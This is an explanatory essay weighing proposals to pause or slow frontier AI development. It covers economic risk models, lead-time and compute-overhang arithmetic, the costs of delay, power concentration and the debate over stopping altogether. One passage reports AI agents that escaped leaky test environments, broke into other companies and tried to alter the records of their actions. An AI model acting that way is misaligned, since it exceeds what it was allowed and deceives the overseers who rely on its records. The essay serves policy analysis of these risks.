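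Nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, builds an economic model around that unknown. The model covers the period from when AI can do all the software engineering in AI research to when AI surpasses top human experts at nearly everything. Gan takes two guesses from the AI Futures Project, that at full speed this period would last 18 months and that it would carry a 75% chance of catastrophe, meaning that people permanently lose control of AI.

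Suppose developers pause for 12 months at the start and continue their usual safety research. In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe is then

1 − e^(−*H*), where *H* = 1.386 × e^(−12*σ*) + *w*.

Here 1.386 is the total danger at full speed, which corresponds to 75%. The rate at which safety research reduces later danger is *σ*, and *w* is the small danger from using existing models during the pause. Different values of *σ* give very different results:

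| Later danger removed by a month of safety research | Chance of catastrophe with a 12-month pause |
|---|---|
| None | 76% |
| 4.2% | 57% |
| 8.3% | 40% |
| 15.8% | 17% |

Gan uses 8.3% only because it reproduces another of the AI Futures Project's guesses, that good regulation would lower the risk to about 40%. In the first row, the pause makes things slightly worse because people use the existing models for an extra year and nobody learns anything that makes the later ones safer.

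The effect of a slowdown also depends on how developers use the freed compute. If they use all of it to serve customers, safety research in the model runs at half its usual speed. If they move it from capability research to safety research, safety research runs at a little over twice its usual speed, producing more than four times as much safety knowledge over the same 12 months as in the first case. But Gan assumes that extra compute has diminishing returns, with 20 times as much making safety research less than three times as fast.

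### A leader eight months ahead

The most common objection is that less careful developers would catch up. Rob Enderle, the analyst who accused Anthropic of promoting its shares, also told SiliconANGLE that countries that ignored a pause would take the lead. How much this matters depends on who slows down and for how long. Suppose the leading developer is 8 months ahead of a rival, and both normally progress at the same speed.

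| Who slows down | Result |
|---|---|
| The leader alone stops for 6 months | It is still 2 months ahead |
| The leader alone stops for 12 months | It ends 4 months behind |
| The leader alone halves its speed | Its lead is gone after 16 months |
| Everyone halves their speed | The order stays the same, and any given capability takes twice as long to reach |

In the last case, the leader also gets twice as long to study each model before its rival builds an equivalent, because the rival now needs 16 months to get to where the leader is today.

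The leader in this example could be a country. Scher and colleagues think that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the two countries paused together without making anyone else stop, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

These calculations assume that the rival's speed does not depend on the leader's, but rivals learn from the leader's work. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a follower that is six months behind at first gets 81% of its progress by learning from the leader. As it closes the gap, it has less left to copy, so it needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. A follower with as much compute as the leader needs only 4.4 months. So a leader can pause for longer before being caught if its rivals mostly copy it than if they do most of their own research.

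### What piles up during a pause

A pause would also create the overhang that Larsen and colleagues warned about, because developers could keep buying chips and thinking of better methods while it lasted.

Gan's assumptions make it possible to estimate the effect of the chips alone. Compute doubles every six months, so a developer has four times as much after a year's pause, which makes research twice as fast. If the developer restarts with the same share of its compute as before, work that would have taken 18 months takes about 11, so the 12-month pause delays the most powerful AI by only about five months. The second half of the increase in capability, where Gan puts three quarters of the danger, takes about two months instead of three.

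Limiting the compute that developers spend on capability research when they restart would solve much of this problem. After a year's pause, a developer that normally spends half its compute on this research could spend one eighth and progress as fast as it would have without the pause. Every new capability would then arrive a year late, and much of the spare compute could go to safety research. This limit wouldn't address better ideas for improving capabilities, which are harder to restrict than chips. But safety researchers also have ideas during a pause, and a slow restart gives developers time to use them.

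### The cost of waiting

Amodei has personal reasons to worry about delay. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and he survived an early cancer that would have been untreatable fifty years ago. He believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years. If he is right, even a short delay would lead to many preventable deaths.

IFP replies that limiting automated AI research doesn't have to slow innovation as a whole, because companies could put more staff and compute into getting existing models to more people. This is a good argument about the benefits existing models can provide, but a weaker one about cures that need better models. Compute used to serve patients also can't be used for safety research. In one of Gan's policies, the developer spends 7.5 months entirely on safety research before continuing, and customers lose 4.1% of the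 value they would have received over five years. Under a more cautious policy, which would still work if safety research turned out to be less productive, customers receive nothing for 30 months and lose 13%.

Whether the delay is worth it depends mostly on how much it reduces the risk. Suppose a year's delay costs 5 million lives that AI-assisted medicine would have saved. About 8 billion people are alive, so if the delay also lowers the chance of AI killing everyone by more than

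5 million ÷ 8 billion = 0.0625 percentage points,

or about one in 1,600, it saves more lives than it costs on average. This is a low bar for anyone who takes extinction seriously, even if the 5 million is several times too small. Someone who thinks the danger is imaginary, or that the extra time wouldn't reduce it, would see only the cost.

### Who would hold the power?

Somebody has to enforce a slowdown, and whoever does gains power over a very important technology. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, made a related complaint two weeks after Anthropic's post, when the US government blocked foreigners from using the company's newest models. At a trade fair in Paris, he compared the ban to banning the printing press, according to TechCentral.ie's *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026). "They want to keep control," he said. He was objecting to limits on who may use AI, not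 on how fast companies develop it, but a government that can enforce a slowdown can probably also restrict who uses AI.

Racing can also concentrate power. IFP points out that a company that automates its research may have much better models for its own staff than anyone else can use. It could gain a huge advantage in business, hacking or persuasion. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (Buterin, 2026), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, worries that a small group in one country could decide who counts as a first-class or second-class citizen.

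A slowdown reduces this danger if it limits development and lets the public keep using existing models, but increases it if companies hold back releases while improving their internal models. Anthropic's decision to stop releasing new frontier models to the public has this drawback, although the company also has good reasons for it.

### What if the danger never comes?

If AI can't take over AI research, or if doing so doesn't speed up progress much, the world could make sacrifices for a slowdown and get little in return. LeCun goes further than most sceptics. In October he told Fortune that he wasn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity and had "zero concerns" about the recent incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). He blamed leaky test environments and said the agents had done "exactly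 what they've been asked to do".

LeCun is right that better containment would have prevented the attack. But nobody asked the agents to break into other companies or to try to alter the records of what they had done, as METR and Redwood found they did. His explanation also doesn't rule out a modest slowdown, because companies need time to build secure test environments, and OpenAI evidently hadn't taken enough.

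A pause can be worth considering even if the danger is well below 75%. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the chance of such an outcome at 5% to 10%. If it is 5% at full speed and safety research works as well as Gan assumes, a 12-month pause lowers it to about 2%. That gain of about 3 percentage points is much smaller than the one in the table, but if losing control of AI means that everyone dies, it is still far larger than one in 1,600. The gain matters less if losing control would usually mean something less terrible.

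Uncertainty about self-improvement is also a reason to prefer a threshold like the one IFP proposed to a halt that starts today.

### The case for stopping altogether

Many people think Amodei's proposals are far too weak. In late 2025 tens of thousands signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". Scher and colleagues wrote their draft treaty to show what such a ban might look like.

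Häggström compares the AI race to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. To him, Amodei's September essay seemed to suggest slowing to 50, when the driver needed to stop. After reading the November essay, he thought 85 would have been a fairer figure. The comparison holds if nobody can tell how close the danger is, however slowly AI develops. If safety research can make the danger easier to see, slowing down helps, but only if the research succeeds before developers reach that danger.

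Much of the disagreement is about how long the research will take. Writing for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small would take many years, not one or two. American developers don't have that long a lead, so they would need an international agreement. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then to try very hard to negotiate. If the talks failed and China kept racing, Lifland thinks American companies should resume, but go as slowly as they could without losing.

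This plan avoids the worst result in the lead-time example, since the leader restarts before its rival overtakes it. But each month of the opening pause uses up time that the leader might need if the talks fail. The pause is worthwhile only if it noticeably improves the chance of a deal.

Mowshowitz objects to Anthropic's strategy, which Amodei calls a "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic sets a good example and customers and job applicants push other companies to match it. Amodei concedes that this works best when Anthropic leads, and that leading also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is therefore running two races, one to superintelligence and one to better safety practices, and drawing other companies into both. He considers even the best practices "woefully inadequate", so he thinks they don't justify speeding up the field. Amodei also admits that a company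 in second place can set an example, which weakens the case for staying in the lead.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, calls the company great if the problems are difficult but within reach of its methods. If they go well beyond that, he writes, "things look rather grim for everyone". He does not claim to know that Anthropic will fail, but he complains that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, his belief that the right choices can make the risks very small. A year or two of pacing might well be enough if the problems are within reach of Anthropic's methods, but probably not if they are much harder.

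*Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) describes the company's apparent plan as racing to build the strongest AI it can control, then pausing to use its lead for alignment work. CA23 considers the plan deeply flawed, partly because Anthropic's lead, as things stand, is expected to be less than a month. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that a company that builds superintelligence because it can't stop the race has an even greater moral duty to do everything it can to change the situation.

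Scott Alexander, a widely read blogger, defended a version of the racing plan in the autumn. He would prefer a global pause but thinks it unlikely. As a backup, he wants careful companies to lead, so that they have time to make their AI safe before reckless ones catch up. He therefore opposed campaigns urging companies to stop unilaterally and worried employees to resign. *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) grants that a global pause will probably not happen. But Mowshowitz doubts that working for a pause ruins the backup plan, since raising the alarm can help with both. Buterin dislikes the backup plan more, and sees little practical difference between it and an openly nationalist race for dominance.

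Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, offers a compromise in which one company would stop its capability research on its own terms, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume training if nobody followed. This avoids much of the catch-up problem. But Irving admits the company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether others were following, which companies are not used to doing.

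Amodei's objection to the 2023 pause could also apply to a halt that lasts until AI is shown to be safe. Today's models may not display the problems of much more capable ones, so researchers might learn less and less from decades of studying them. Scher and colleagues see the same possibility as a reason to stop. They expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only in AI so capable that people could not recover from a failure, so nobody could safely learn about those problems by building it. If they are right, researchers have to solve the problems mostly in theory and on weaker models, even if that is slow.

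### When does slowing down help?

A slowdown is most likely to help if every developer near the frontier takes part and moves the freed staff and compute to safety work. Timing is harder to get right. A late pause lets researchers study models that show more of the dangerous behaviour, which Gan allows may make their work more productive. But an early pause protects people from more of the models that follow, and a late one can't undo damage already done. The best time is therefore after models become worth studying and before they can do great harm, though people may not recognise it when it comes.

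A slowdown does harm if it only hands the lead to somebody less careful, or if developers learn little and then rush to make up the lost time. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan finds that some rules make the leading country's AI safer but increase the total danger to the world if the follower keeps racing. A cap on monthly risk or a requirement to use older models for AI research can have this effect. Both slow the leader most near the end of the race, so the follower catches up when both countries have very powerful AI. Rules that reserve a share of compute for safety and for customers spread the delay more evenly.

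Amodei's waiting period is a rule about using older models for research, so it would be safer if Chinese developers followed it too. But it would last only 60 to 90 days, so its effect in either direction would be fairly small. Anthropic's own measures are smaller still. Lifland estimates that the six-week delay to pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues. Moving more than 100 people to safety work may well do more good than the delay.
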